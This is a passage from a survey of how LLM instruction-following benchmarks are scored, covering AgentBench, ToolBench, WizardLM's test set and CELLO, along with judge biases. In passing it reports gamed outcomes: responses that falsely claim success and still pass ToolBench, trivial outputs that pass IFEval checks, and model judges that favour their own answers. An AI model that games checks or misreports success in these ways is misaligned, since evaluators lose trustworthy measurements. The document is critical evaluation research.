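AgentBench's best evidence about instruction following is its breakdown of how runs ended. An "invalid format" means the model did not write its response in the form the prompt required. An "invalid action" means the form was right but the action was not allowed or had the wrong details. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute both mostly to poor instruction following. A run is "out of turns" if the agent used up its allowed turns or kept repeating itself. A "completed" run ended normally, but its result may be wrong.

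| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Household | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
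| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

The few remaining runs exceeded the amount of text that a model could process.

Over half of the database runs ended because the model's response broke the required format. The database prompt tells the model to label its action and to put a single command in a code block. In one task, GPT-4 had to change the capacity listed for the Princeton Tigers team to 45,000. It explained how the right command works and gave a template with placeholder names, but left out both the label and the actual command, so its response was unusable. Liu, Yu and colleagues suspect that models fall back on patterns from their training in such cases.

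As with exams, the final score doesn't distinguish format errors from other errors, so a failed database task scores zero whether the model wrote a wrong command or left out the label. In the household environment, where a run ends normally only if the agent finishes the task, the average success rate is 13%, and invalid actions account for about three quarters of all failures. Someone who saw only the success rate might conclude that the models were bad at planning.

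The breakdown also depends on how strictly each environment treats mistakes. The database environment allows no retry after a badly formatted response, while the card game allows five attempts. In the household environment, the scorer replaces a badly formatted response with the most similar permitted action, so the zero in the household "invalid format" column doesn't show that the models followed the format.

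Comparing models is more reliable than comparing environments because all models faced the same rules. Across AgentBench, 10.4% of the open models' runs ended in an invalid format and 13.6% in an invalid action, compared with 6.0% and 4.6% for the commercial models. These figures cover only simple constraints, such as including a label or choosing an action from a list.

### Pass-or-fail scores and partial credit

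HumanEval scores each problem as pass or fail, but the average over its 164 problems still separates smaller models. In tests by Liu, Xia and colleagues, models with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored between 2.4% and 37.8%. These results are a counterexample to the complaint by He and colleagues that pass-or-fail scoring can't distinguish between smaller models.

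The complaint fits AgentBench better, though pass-or-fail scoring is not the main reason. The small open model oasst-12b scored zero in five of the eight environments, including the knowledge graph, the card game and the puzzles, which all give partial credit. Partial credit can't separate models that fail before earning any. The model's best score, 1.4%, came from the operating system tasks, which are pass-or-fail.

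Scoring individual steps can help with long tasks that models only partly complete. Liu, Yu and colleagues report step success for web browsing because even the best models finished fewer than 10% of the tasks. GPT-4 got 29% of the steps right.

The main argument against partial credit is that it can reward useless work. AgentBench's web shopping task counts the requested attributes and options that the product has, adds one if the price is within the limit, and divides the sum by the highest possible total. It then lowers the reward if the agent bought the wrong type of product. Suppose a user wants a machine-washable, queen-size bedspread in redwood for under $70, and the agent buys a machine-washable one in blue and the wrong size for $60. The reward is (1 + 0 + 1)/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.5, but the user will have to send the bedspread back.

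Partial credit for code has the same weakness. A function meant to recognise prime numbers that always answers "no" would pass every test on a number that is not prime. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, which introduced a larger set of programming problems, reports the share of unit tests passed as well as the share of problems solved, because models solved so few. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* also includes results on APPS but leaves out the share of tests passed.

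Strict scoring discards information about which requirements a model met. One docstring specified a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four numbers. Codex's program changed y and x correctly, but it left w unchanged and multiplied only two of the numbers. Under pass-or-fail scoring, this program gets the same zero as an empty one. That is reasonable for a user who needs the right number, but unhelpful for a developer who wants to know which requirements the model tends to miss. CELLO, by He and colleagues, gives partial credit instead. AgentBench's breakdown adds the reason for a failure without giving credit for it.

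### Flawed checks and memorised interfaces

Benchmarks with more realistic tasks can still have faulty tests. SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems in software projects to fix, then runs tests on the result. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that among the tasks models often failed, many had tests that were too narrow or too wide and rejected working solutions. In contrast, HumanEval's tests accepted an incorrect function that could return unsorted results. OpenAI also found that SWE-bench Verified scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant projects in training, and it stopped using the benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues recorded known quality problems, such as contamination, wrong answers or unstable set-ups, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

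Even with sound checks, an agent can score well because it has memorised a benchmark's interface, meaning the names and formats of the actions it can take. Developers often train agents on recordings of a stronger model solving tasks in the same environments they later use for testing. To examine what this training teaches, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the actions in 16 environments from AgentBench and AgentGym, a similar benchmark. They kept the tasks and the descriptions of what each action does. One version replaced the names with synonyms, and the other replaced them with meaningless symbols.

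The AgentLM models in this selection of results had trained on recordings from AgentBench:

| Agent | Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14b | Web shopping | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b | Database | 42.0 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| AgentLM-14b | Database | 38.0 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Web shopping | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | Web shopping | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

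AgentLM-14b looks better than GPT-3.5 on the original web shopping tasks, but it can hardly do them when the actions are renamed. Gu and colleagues found that trained agents often kept trying the old names. However, renaming did not lower AgentLM-14b's performance on the database tasks. GPT-5-mini, which Gu and colleagues did not train on such recordings, also failed almost completely at web shopping when the names were symbols, so a large drop alone does not prove memorisation.

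The comparison before and after training is more convincing. On AgentGym's household tasks, training raised the score of Gemma3-4b, a small Google model, from 7.5 to 30.5. When the actions were renamed, the trained version scored 10.5 and 4.5, close to the untrained version's 7 and 5. In other cases, trained agents kept part of their advantage under the new names, so the training had also taught them something about the tasks.

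An agent's instruction includes the list of actions it may use. If those actions are renamed, an agent that keeps using an old name is not following the current list. The original benchmark can't detect this because the old names are still correct there.

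## Scores given by a judge, WizardLM's test set and ToolBench

WizardLM's test set and ToolBench, the last two benchmarks from the 2023 comparison, rely on people or language models to judge open-ended responses.

### How Evol-Instruct makes instructions harder

WizardLM is a chat model that Xu, Sun and colleagues introduced in *WizardLM* (2023). They built it by training LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on instructions that ChatGPT had made harder. Their method, Evol-Instruct, starts with 52,000 mostly simple instructions and rewrites them in four rounds. In each round, ChatGPT rewrites each instruction using one of six prompts, picked at random. Five of the prompts make the instruction harder:

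- "Add constraints" asks for one more requirement.
- "Deepening" makes a question broader or more detailed.
- "Concretizing" replaces general concepts with specific ones.
- "Increase reasoning steps" asks for reasoning in several steps.
- "Complicate input" adds material such as code, a table or a data file.

The sixth prompt produces a new, rarer instruction in the same field.

The "add constraints" prompt limits ChatGPT to adding 10 to 20 words at a time. For example, ChatGPT could add "and keep it under 80 words so that it fits on the lift door" to "Write a notice saying that the water will be off". Xu and colleagues then discard a rewrite as failed if ChatGPT classifies it as equivalent to the original, if it copies phrases such as "rewritten prompt", or if the model's response to it is short and contains "sorry". They return the original instruction to the pool for another try.

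Four rounds produced 250,000 instructions, and Xu and colleagues trained WizardLM on 70,000 of them. Many of these probably gained no explicit constraint. With six equally likely prompts, the chance of an instruction going through four rounds without the "add constraints" prompt is (5/6)⁴, or about 48%. The other prompts can make an instruction harder without adding any requirement for the response.

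### The test set and its annotators

Evol-Instruct produced WizardLM's training data but not its test set, which Xu and colleagues nonetheless call the "Evol-Instruct testset". The test set has 218 human-written instructions from open-source projects, online platforms and forums. Xu and colleagues sorted them into 29 skills, such as writing, mathematics, debugging and complex formats. Each also has a difficulty level from 1 to 10. A prompt in the paper's appendix uses the same scale to have ChatGPT rate "difficulty and complexity" as a single number.

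An instruction can have a high difficulty level without having many constraints. One at level 10 asks only for a simple version control system in C++. Another, at level 8, is a multiple-choice question about which of four substances is the most toxic. A third, also at level 8, does make several requests, asking for the benefits and risks of high-intensity interval training, a comparison with other aerobic exercise, examples of workouts, and an explanation of how these improve performance, endurance and health.

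Ten annotators ranked the responses of four models to these instructions without knowing which model had written which. They could give equal ranks. Xu and colleagues then counted how often each model ranked above another:

| Instructions | WizardLM ranked higher | ChatGPT ranked higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.0% | 40.8% | 31.2% |
| Difficulty 8 and above | 42.9% | 35.0% | 22.1% |

ChatGPT won overall, but the annotators preferred WizardLM on the hardest instructions. Xu and colleagues took this as evidence that Evol-Instruct makes a model better at handling complex instructions. However, the lead is only 7.9 points on part of a small test set, and some of the hard instructions have few constraints.

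GPT-4 scored ChatGPT above WizardLM even on the hard instructions, where the annotators preferred WizardLM. It compared the models' responses in pairs, with WizardLM's response first for odd-numbered instructions and second for even-numbered ones. WizardLM's scores averaged 78% of ChatGPT's across the 29 skills and about 88% on the hard instructions.

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. People liked tidy formatting, and when the responses were otherwise similar, they gave extra credit for code and mathematics that worked. Favoring tidy formatting makes the human ranking weaker evidence of instruction following, because a response can win on layout that the instruction didn't ask for, but rewarding working code makes it stronger evidence, since working code is part of what the user wanted.

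### Preferred responses that break a constraint

The annotators judged relevance, knowledge, reasoning, calculation and accuracy. These criteria don't involve checking each requirement in an instruction, so a response can win without meeting every requirement.

The responses to the question about interval training show how this can happen. ChatGPT's response describes three workouts with exact timings but doesn't explain how any of them improves performance, endurance or health. WizardLM's also describes three workouts, and follows each with nearly the same sentence saying that it has all these benefits. Alpaca, an older model in the comparison, gives no workouts at all. An annotator could reasonably rank ChatGPT's response first for its timings, even though it leaves out the explanation that the question asked for last.

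An experiment with summaries shows that this can be common. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Each summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article, and it met the length constraint if its word count was within 10% of that target. Only 20% of Kimi K2's first drafts and 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's met the constraint, so both models must have missed it for at least 73% of the articles. For those articles, whichever draft a judge preferred had broken the constraint.

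### ToolBench's instructions

ToolBench tests whether models can carry out requests using online services. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 16,464 APIs, which let programs use such services, from the RapidAPI marketplace. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of a few APIs at a time and had it write instructions that would require them. In one example from their prompt, a user wants to name a cat after the basketball player Kobe Bryant and hold a party for it, and asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel near home in Houston.

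This instruction is complex in the sense that it contains several tasks. A model works on it by calling an API, reading the result and deciding what to do next, until it gives a final answer or gives up.

Qin and colleagues built an automatic judge, ToolEval, which uses ChatGPT to produce a pass rate and a win rate. They used a judge instead of an answer key because the services' results change over time and a model can solve a task in many ways.

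### The pass rate

To decide whether a response passes, ChatGPT first has to judge whether the available APIs could solve the instruction. It then applies these rules:

| Instruction | What the model did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Gave a final answer that completely resolves the instruction | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave an incomplete answer or refused, although the APIs had returned valid information | Fail |
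| Solvable | Gave an unhelpful answer or refused, after trying all the APIs and getting nothing valid | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave an answer that ChatGPT cannot assess | Unsure |
| Solvable | Gave up after trying all the APIs extensively and getting nothing useful | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave up after a few calls, or despite getting valid information | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Resolved the instruction anyway | Pass |
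| Unsolvable | Refused in its final answer | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Gave up | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Falsely claimed to have completed the task | Fail |

ChatGPT judges each response at least four times, and the majority verdict counts.

In four of the six ways to pass, the response does not do what the user asked. This is reasonable, because if the hotel service is down, an honest refusal is better than an invented hotel. But the pass rate then combines completed tasks with justified failures, so a model that "passed" 65% of instructions may have completed fewer than 65% of them.

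### The win rate

The win rate compares a model's attempt with one by ChatGPT on the same instruction. If only one attempt passed, it wins automatically. If both passed or both failed, the judge compares them on six criteria:

- how much of the necessary information the final answer contains
- how accurately it describes what the model did
- how well it explains any failure
- how many milestones the model reached
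- how many potentially useful APIs it tried
- how few calls it repeated, if the attempts used the same number of APIs

A majority vote over at least four judgements again decides the result. Qin and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so GPT-4 using their search method, which won 64.2% of comparisons and tied 12.4%, has a win rate of 70.4%.

Several of these criteria concern how the model worked, which the user may not care about. For example, the fifth criterion favours a model that tries three hotel services even when the first one returned a good result, though the user gains nothing from the extra searches.

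### Is the pass rate objective?

Qin and colleagues compared ToolEval's ChatGPT judge with human annotators on 300 instructions for each method they sampled. ChatGPT agreed with people on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of win verdicts. The 87.1% is well above the agreement of about 56% expected if people and ChatGPT each passed two thirds of responses at random. Qin and colleagues also found that human experts often disagreed about which of two solutions was better.

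As with AgentBench's puzzles, agreement with people doesn't make the score objective. The rules leave ChatGPT to judge whether an instruction is solvable, whether the model tried hard enough and whether the answer is complete, so the 2023 comparison's "objective" label for this metric is doubtful.

The label may refer to an earlier version of the metric. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original pass rate counted a response as passed if the model reached the step "Finish with final answer" within its limit. A program can check that, so the original version was objective, but a wrong answer could pass. When Chen and colleagues used this version, they added a keyword filter to remove answers with words such as "sorry".

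They also tested the newer version with two releases of GPT-3.5 as the judge. ToolLLaMA, the model that Qin and colleagues trained on ToolBench, had an average pass rate of 32% with one release and 51% with the other, mainly because the releases disagreed about which instructions were solvable. Chen and colleagues' own model came first with both judges, so the scores were still useful for comparing models under the same judge, but a ToolBench pass rate means little unless the judge's exact version is reported.

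### Running ToolBench again

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the original tests and got lower scores. These are the pass rates for one group of 200 instructions, each involving a single tool. "Single path" means the model follows one line of reasoning, and "search" means it can go back and try another.

| Model and method | Original | Repeated | Change in points | Relative change |
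|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, single path | 41.5 | 35.2 | −6.3 | −15.2% |
| ChatGPT, search | 54.5 | 53.2 | −1.3 | −2.4% |
| ToolLLaMA, single path | 25.0 | 15.0 | −10.0 | −40.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, search | 57.0 | 34.0 | −23.0 | −40.4% |

The relative changes here are calculated from the scores. Guo and colleagues report a drop of 32.5% for the first row, which doesn't match their own figures.

ToolLLaMA with search originally beat ChatGPT with search by 2.5 points, but in the repeated tests it trailed by 19.2 points.

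One cause was the APIs themselves. When Guo and colleagues called all 16,464, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. About a quarter of all the calls failed because of errors in processing the benchmark's local API documentation, which they later fixed. If those calls had all succeeded, the success rate would have been about 70%. The other failures included lost connections, changed parameters and missing authorisation.

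The judge was another cause. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the same 200 instructions three times with each method. The judge found 23 to 40 instructions unsolvable in the single-path runs and 54 to 68 in the search runs, although an instruction's solvability should not depend on the method a model uses to attempt it.

These verdicts had a large effect because, in the version that Guo and colleagues tested, every response to an "unsolvable" instruction passed, even if it falsely claimed success. In one search run, responses to 110 of the 200 instructions (55%) passed, but the judge marked only 22 answers as solutions, so at least 88 of the passes went to other responses.

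Guo and colleagues also checked the GPT-3.5 judge against human labels. It matched them on 65% of questions about whether a task was solvable, 68% of those about whether an answer solved the task, and 56% of comparisons between two attempts. These figures are much lower than the agreement Qin and colleagues reported. The two studies used different samples, and Guo and colleagues' were small, with only 50 comparisons, but the results give little reason to trust the original judge.

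### Simulated APIs

StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues' revised benchmark, replaces many live API responses with stored or simulated ones. When a model calls an API, the system first looks for a stored response to the same call. If it finds none, it tries the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible response based on the API's documentation and up to five real examples. The system stores the new response so later models that make the same call get the same result.

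Guo and colleagues also fixed the list of solvable instructions in advance, using votes from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 to narrow the 1,100 test instructions to 765. They replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It agreed with human labels on 74% of questions about answers and 78% of comparisons.

The simulation made scores much more stable. When Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools, the average pass rate changed by less than two points for each of the eight combinations of model and method they tested. Human annotators also had trouble telling simulated responses from real ones.

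A simulated weather service can return a believable but wrong temperature, so the benchmark can test whether a model chooses a service, calls it correctly and uses the result, but not whether the user would get true information. The benchmark also relies heavily on GPT-4 Turbo, which simulates the services, grades the responses and is one of the models being tested.

Researchers still use ToolBench's pass and win rates. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of 85.5% to 93.0% for GPT-5.2 on three groups of tasks with its own method, which checks conditions before and after each tool call. With a simple single-path method, the same model scored between 58.3% and 65.0%. A ToolBench score therefore reflects the software around a model as well as the model. The paper's win rates are against a newer model, Qwen3-235B, so they can't be compared with the win rates from 2023.

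### Order bias

A judge that compares two responses can favour one because of its position in the prompt. Researchers test for this by swapping the responses and asking again. If the judge picks the first position both times, it has chosen a different response each time, so at least one verdict must be wrong.

This bias persists in recent models. Zarei and colleagues found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent of their four judges, and in up to 53% for the least consistent. They had matched the summaries for length, so many pairs were close in quality, which probably made reversals more common.

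The size of the position bias depends strongly on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), each pair of summaries was judged in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second both times for 68 pairs and the first both times for 38, which is close to having no preference for either position.

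The direction of position bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Zarei and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In seven of their eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could change which summary had the advantage.

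Alternating the order of the answers across a test set, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-4, keeps the judge's position bias from always favoring the same model, but verdicts that depend on the order still count toward the score. Suppose a judge gives consistent verdicts on 60% of pairs, with model A winning 80% of those, and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 40%. With alternation, A's win rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%, which understates its lead.

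A better correction is to judge every pair in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, counts a win only if both verdicts agree. This requires twice as many judgments and leaves more pairs without a winner.

Zarei and colleagues also let the judges declare a tie and had them compare the summaries on separate criteria before choosing. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Part of the improvement may come from judges declaring ties when a pair is close. The test measures only the judges' consistency, not their agreement with people.

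### Length bias

Judges also tend to favour longer responses. When Zarei and colleagues' judges compared the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winner and loser differed by only about 14 words on average. Some of these wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more facts. But Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, cite an experiment in which long medical responses got high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

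To remove most of the length differences, Zarei and colleagues used a program that counted the words in each summary and reported to the model how far the count was from the target. The model then rewrote the summary until it met the limit. The longer revised summary still won 57% of decided pairs, so the correction removed most but not all of the effect.

This correction works well for comparing content, but it is unsuitable for a benchmark that tests whether models obey length limits, because it removes the failures that the benchmark should count.

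### Preference for a model's own responses

A third concern is that model judges favour their own responses. A simple count of how often a judge votes for itself can't establish this, since its responses may really be better. Ansari and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same response. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The bias for one answer is

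average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own model

where rank 1 is best. If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is 2. The average was 1.22 positions, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Giving the judges scoring criteria did not remove the bias, and revealing the models' names reduced it by only about 0.09 positions.

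Other results are less uniform. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges overrated their own answers on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, while others underrated theirs. Zarei and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120b, the only model in their study that both wrote and judged summaries, showed no overall preference for its own.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of judges' apparent bias towards their own answers comes from uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so it sometimes votes for its own wrong answer. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring itself.

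In one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured bias across their experiments to uncertainty. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

The remaining bias may be greater in stronger models. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Roytburg and colleagues found no positive bias in the three smallest Qwen2.5 models after the correction. In the larger ones, the bias rose from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.9 at 32 billion. This fits Ansari and colleagues' finding of a clear bias in much newer models.

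The two studies also measure different things. Suppose a model's outputs favor a certain drug as the best treatment. The model will recommend the drug in its own answer and give a high rank to any answer that recommends it. Ansari and colleagues' measure would count this as a preference for its own answer, although the model may be favoring the recommendation regardless of who wrote it. Either way, this harms a benchmark, because the model gets a higher score from itself than from other judges.

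Ansari and colleagues recommend using several judges from different companies to reduce the problem. Another approach is to compare two responses written by the same model, as in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, so that a judge's preference for its own writing cannot favour either one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the bias by subtracting independent reference scores from the scores a judge gives its own responses.

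ToolBench's original set-up had only one of these safeguards, the check against human verdicts. ChatGPT judged the responses, but it was also one of the models tested and the baseline for the win rate, and it had generated ToolLLaMA's training examples.

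## CELLO's graded rules for complex instructions

CELLO is the benchmark He and colleagues built to fill the gap they saw in their 2023 comparison. It gives models open-ended instructions and scores the responses with programs that give partial credit, so it needs neither a single right answer nor a model judge.

### Where the instructions come from

The design starts from eight features that can make an instruction complex. Four concern the task description and four concern the input text. The examples come from the paper's overview of the benchmark:

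| Part | Feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Several tasks | Translate a JSON text into English, then merge the Chinese and English answers |
| Task description | Semantic constraints | Use only relationships from a given list, such as "Participant" and "Winner" |
| Task description | Format constraints | Fill in a template with fields for thoughts and code |
| Task description | Quantity constraints | Write an introduction within 100 words |
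| Input text | Mixed kinds of information | Find a salary in a text written in SQL, a database language |
| Input text | Long context | Answer questions from a passage of 2,024 words |
| Input text | Noise | Work from a transcript of a conversation, with every "uh" left in |
| Input text | Several turns | Describe the first person in an earlier reply in more detail |

CELLO has 523 samples covering nine tasks. Four are harder versions of common language tasks: summarising long texts, answering questions about a text, extracting keywords and extracting other information. The other five are planning the next step with a set of tools, reading structured text such as SQL or JSON, guided writing, detailed brainstorming, and following "meta-prompts", elaborate prompts for making a model generate data.

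Some of CELLO's instructions came from a six-month log of 90,000 interactions between users and the researchers' own chatbot. Experts in fields such as finance and education wrote the meta-prompts. Some of the planning prompts came from LangChain, a toolkit for building software around language models.

The expert prompts were complex but resembled each other, and many of the logged instructions were simple. He and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5-turbo write new planning tasks, new questions about the texts and differently worded requests for summaries. The model also added constraints and further turns to simple writing and brainstorming requests. For example, it turned a request for five ways to solve everyday problems into a request for a Markdown table with keywords, an introduction and steps for each method. CELLO is thus partly synthetic, and the figure of 90,000 interactions is the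 size of one of its sources, not the number of samples in the benchmark.

The prompt for the writing tasks told GPT-3.5-turbo to make only changes that a program could evaluate and to avoid "subjective and vague instructions". This made the samples easier to score but steered them away from requirements such as a friendly tone. However, one of the prompt's examples includes a request for "a touch of eloquence", which none of CELLO's rules can check.

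Three people annotated each sample. CELLO includes a sample only if at least two of them agreed on its count limit and on whether a program should be able to parse the output. Each scoring keyword also needed support from at least two annotators.

GPT-4 drafted most of the keywords about content. It extracted key phrases from the task description, such as the names of functions the model may use. For facts in the input text, GPT-4 answered the instruction and then listed the keywords in its answer that related to the input. The annotators checked the keywords and added more.

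He and colleagues had rejected GPT-4 as a judge because of its biases, though its answers still shaped the key used to score every model, including GPT-4. The human check reduces this problem, but an annotator looking at a plausible list will probably spot a wrong keyword more easily than they will think of another wording that deserves the same credit.

### The four formulas

A sample can have up to four criteria, each with a score from 0 to 1:

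| Criterion | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count limit | Number of words, sentences or items | l/n above a maximum; n/l below a minimum; otherwise 1 |
| Answer format | A required structure, such as JSON | (p + k)/2 |
| Task-prescribed phrases | Content that the task description requires | k |
| Input-dependent query | Content that the response should take from the input text | (1 − B) × k |

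Here n is the number of words or sentences in the response, l is the limit, and k is the share of keywords from the criterion's own list that appear in the response. The variable p is 1 if a program can parse the response in the required format and 0 if it can't. B is the response's BLEU similarity to the input text.

A 125-word response to an instruction with a 100-word limit scores 100/125, or 0.8. If the instruction sets a 100-word minimum, a 60-word response scores 0.6. He and colleagues included no rule for exact word counts because they considered them meaningless to test. Models process text in tokens, which don't match words, so they can hardly tell the exact count. When a user asks for a longer or shorter version of an earlier text, the response scores 1 if the length changed in the right direction and 0 if it did not.

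The factor 1 − B penalises copying. Some models repeat the input text when they fail to understand an instruction, and the repeated text may contain every keyword. If a response has three of four keywords and a BLEU similarity of 0.2 to the input, its score is 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6.

One CELLO sample shows how the criteria combine. The model has to extract the time, location, magnitude, depth and epicentre position from a news report about a magnitude 4.3 earthquake in the Chinese city of Haicheng, and give them in JSON. The format keywords are the opening and closing braces, the task keywords include "time" and "magnitude", and the input keywords include "November 14, 2008".

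Suppose a response has both braces but is missing a comma, so a program can't parse it. Its format score is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. If it has four of the five field names, it scores 0.8 for task-prescribed phrases. If it has three of the four facts and the same copying penalty as before, it scores 0.6 for the input-dependent query. The average is 0.63, whereas a pass-or-fail rule would give the response zero.

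### The case for partial credit

He and colleagues object that pass-or-fail scoring can't tell smaller models apart. They also favor partial credit for format because a response that a program can't parse may still follow some of the required patterns, which they take as evidence of an ability to follow complex instructions.

Broken JSON is closer to the goal than a paragraph of prose, but a single missing comma makes it unreadable to software.

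Partial credit also hides how often a model meets a requirement. Suppose model A keeps to a 100-word limit four times out of five and writes 1,000 words the other time. Its average score is (4 + 0.1)/5 = 0.82. Model B writes 125 words every time and scores 0.80. The scores are almost equal, but model A usually meets the limit and model B never does. Reporting a task-level pass rate with the graded score would show this difference.

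The count formula is especially lenient with large violations. A response twice as long as the limit gets half credit, and one ten times as long still gets 0.1. The rule for revisions is also lenient, since cutting a 300-word text to 299 words earns full credit for shortening it.

### Keywords as a stand-in for meaning

Three of the four criteria depend on keywords. A match shows only that the response contains certain words.

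A response can contain the right keywords and still be false. In the earthquake sample, a response could give "Haicheng City" as the time and "November 14, 2008" as the location. It would still be valid JSON with the right field names, and every keyword would match. Another sample asks for a table of five coffee brands and then, in a second turn, for their origins. Its task keyword is "Origin", so a table that gives Iceland as the origin of every brand would get full credit for that criterion.

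Correct responses can also lack the expected words. A model might write the date of the earthquake as "2008-11-14", a common date format in JSON, and a search for "November 14, 2008" would not find it. Nor would a search find synonyms or translations, unless the annotators had listed them.

The copying penalty can also lower the score of a correct response. When the user asks for an extra column in the coffee table, the model has to repeat almost the whole table from the previous turn, which is part of the input text. If the response has a BLEU similarity of 0.4 to that text, it can't score more than 0.6 for the input-dependent query.

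CELLO has no criterion for tone, style or quality of reasoning, so a rude notice about the water repairs would score as well as a friendly one.

IFEval, another benchmark with programmed checks, has similar weaknesses. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an IFEval item that a model can pass by producing any single letter. Such empty responses earn less credit under CELLO's keyword lists, since each sample usually requires some content, but this scoring treats the presence of certain words as a sign that the content is right.

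### How complex the samples are

He et al. describe CELLO's instructions as generally longer and more complex than those of other benchmarks. Their own statistics let readers check this for each task. The table has eleven rows because writing and brainstorming each have a single-turn and a multi-turn version. The last column is calculated from the number of samples that have each criterion.

| Task | Samples | Average instruction length (words) | Criteria per sample |
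|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword extraction | 15 | 1,579 | 3.0 |
| Planning | 52 | 1,606 | 2.8 |
| Brainstorming, multi-turn | 52 | 31 | 2.8 |
| Brainstorming, single-turn | 20 | 70 | 2.8 |
| Information extraction | 49 | 295 | 2.7 |
| Writing, multi-turn | 57 | 51 | 2.3 |
| Meta-prompts | 20 | 933 | 2.2 |
| Writing, single-turn | 23 | 107 | 1.7 |
| Structured text | 38 | 1,390 | 1.2 |
| Question answering | 89 | 814 | 1.0 |
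| Summarisation | 108 | 562 | 1.0 |

The average length of 676 words in the 2023 comparison is the unweighted mean of these eleven averages, so the 15 keyword extraction samples count as much as the 108 summarisation samples. Weighting by sample count gives about 640 words. Neither figure describes a typical sample well, since the task averages range from 31 to 1,606 words. The lengths for the multi-turn tasks also exclude most of the earlier conversation, which averages 559 words for brainstorming and 656 for writing.

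The task descriptions themselves are often short. In five of the rows, which contain 344 of the 523 samples, they average between 25 and 45 words, shorter than the average instruction in WizardLM's test set.

The samples have an average of 1.9 of the four criteria. All 197 samples for question answering and summarisation, 38% of the total, have only one. So do 32 of the samples with structured text, which brings the share of samples with a single criterion to 44%.

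One criterion can cover several constraints. The five pieces of information in the earthquake sample fall under one criterion but are five constraints by most ways of counting. CELLO's instructions therefore have more constraints than these figures suggest, although the exact number is unclear. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* compares the average number of constraints in six benchmarks and lists CELLO's as not available.

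CELLO scores question answering and summarisation on a single criterion, the input-dependent query, which rewards a response for containing the right facts. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* distinguishes task accuracy (whether the core output is correct) from compliance with rules about format, style or structure. By that distinction, over a third of CELLO's samples measure only accuracy. They are a reasonable test of whether a model can read a long, noisy text, but that is close to testing reading comprehension.

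Keyword extraction and planning are the tasks closest to the long instructions with many constraints that the 2023 comparison found missing from other benchmarks. Their instructions average about 1,600 words and have about three criteria each. The two tasks make up 67 samples, or 13% of the benchmark.

### The 2023 results

He and colleagues tested 34 models, of which they classed 19 as Chinese-oriented and 15 as English-oriented. These are some of the scores:

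| Model | Overall | Count limit | Answer format | Task-prescribed phrases | Input-dependent query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.822 | 0.724 | 0.911 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.794 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
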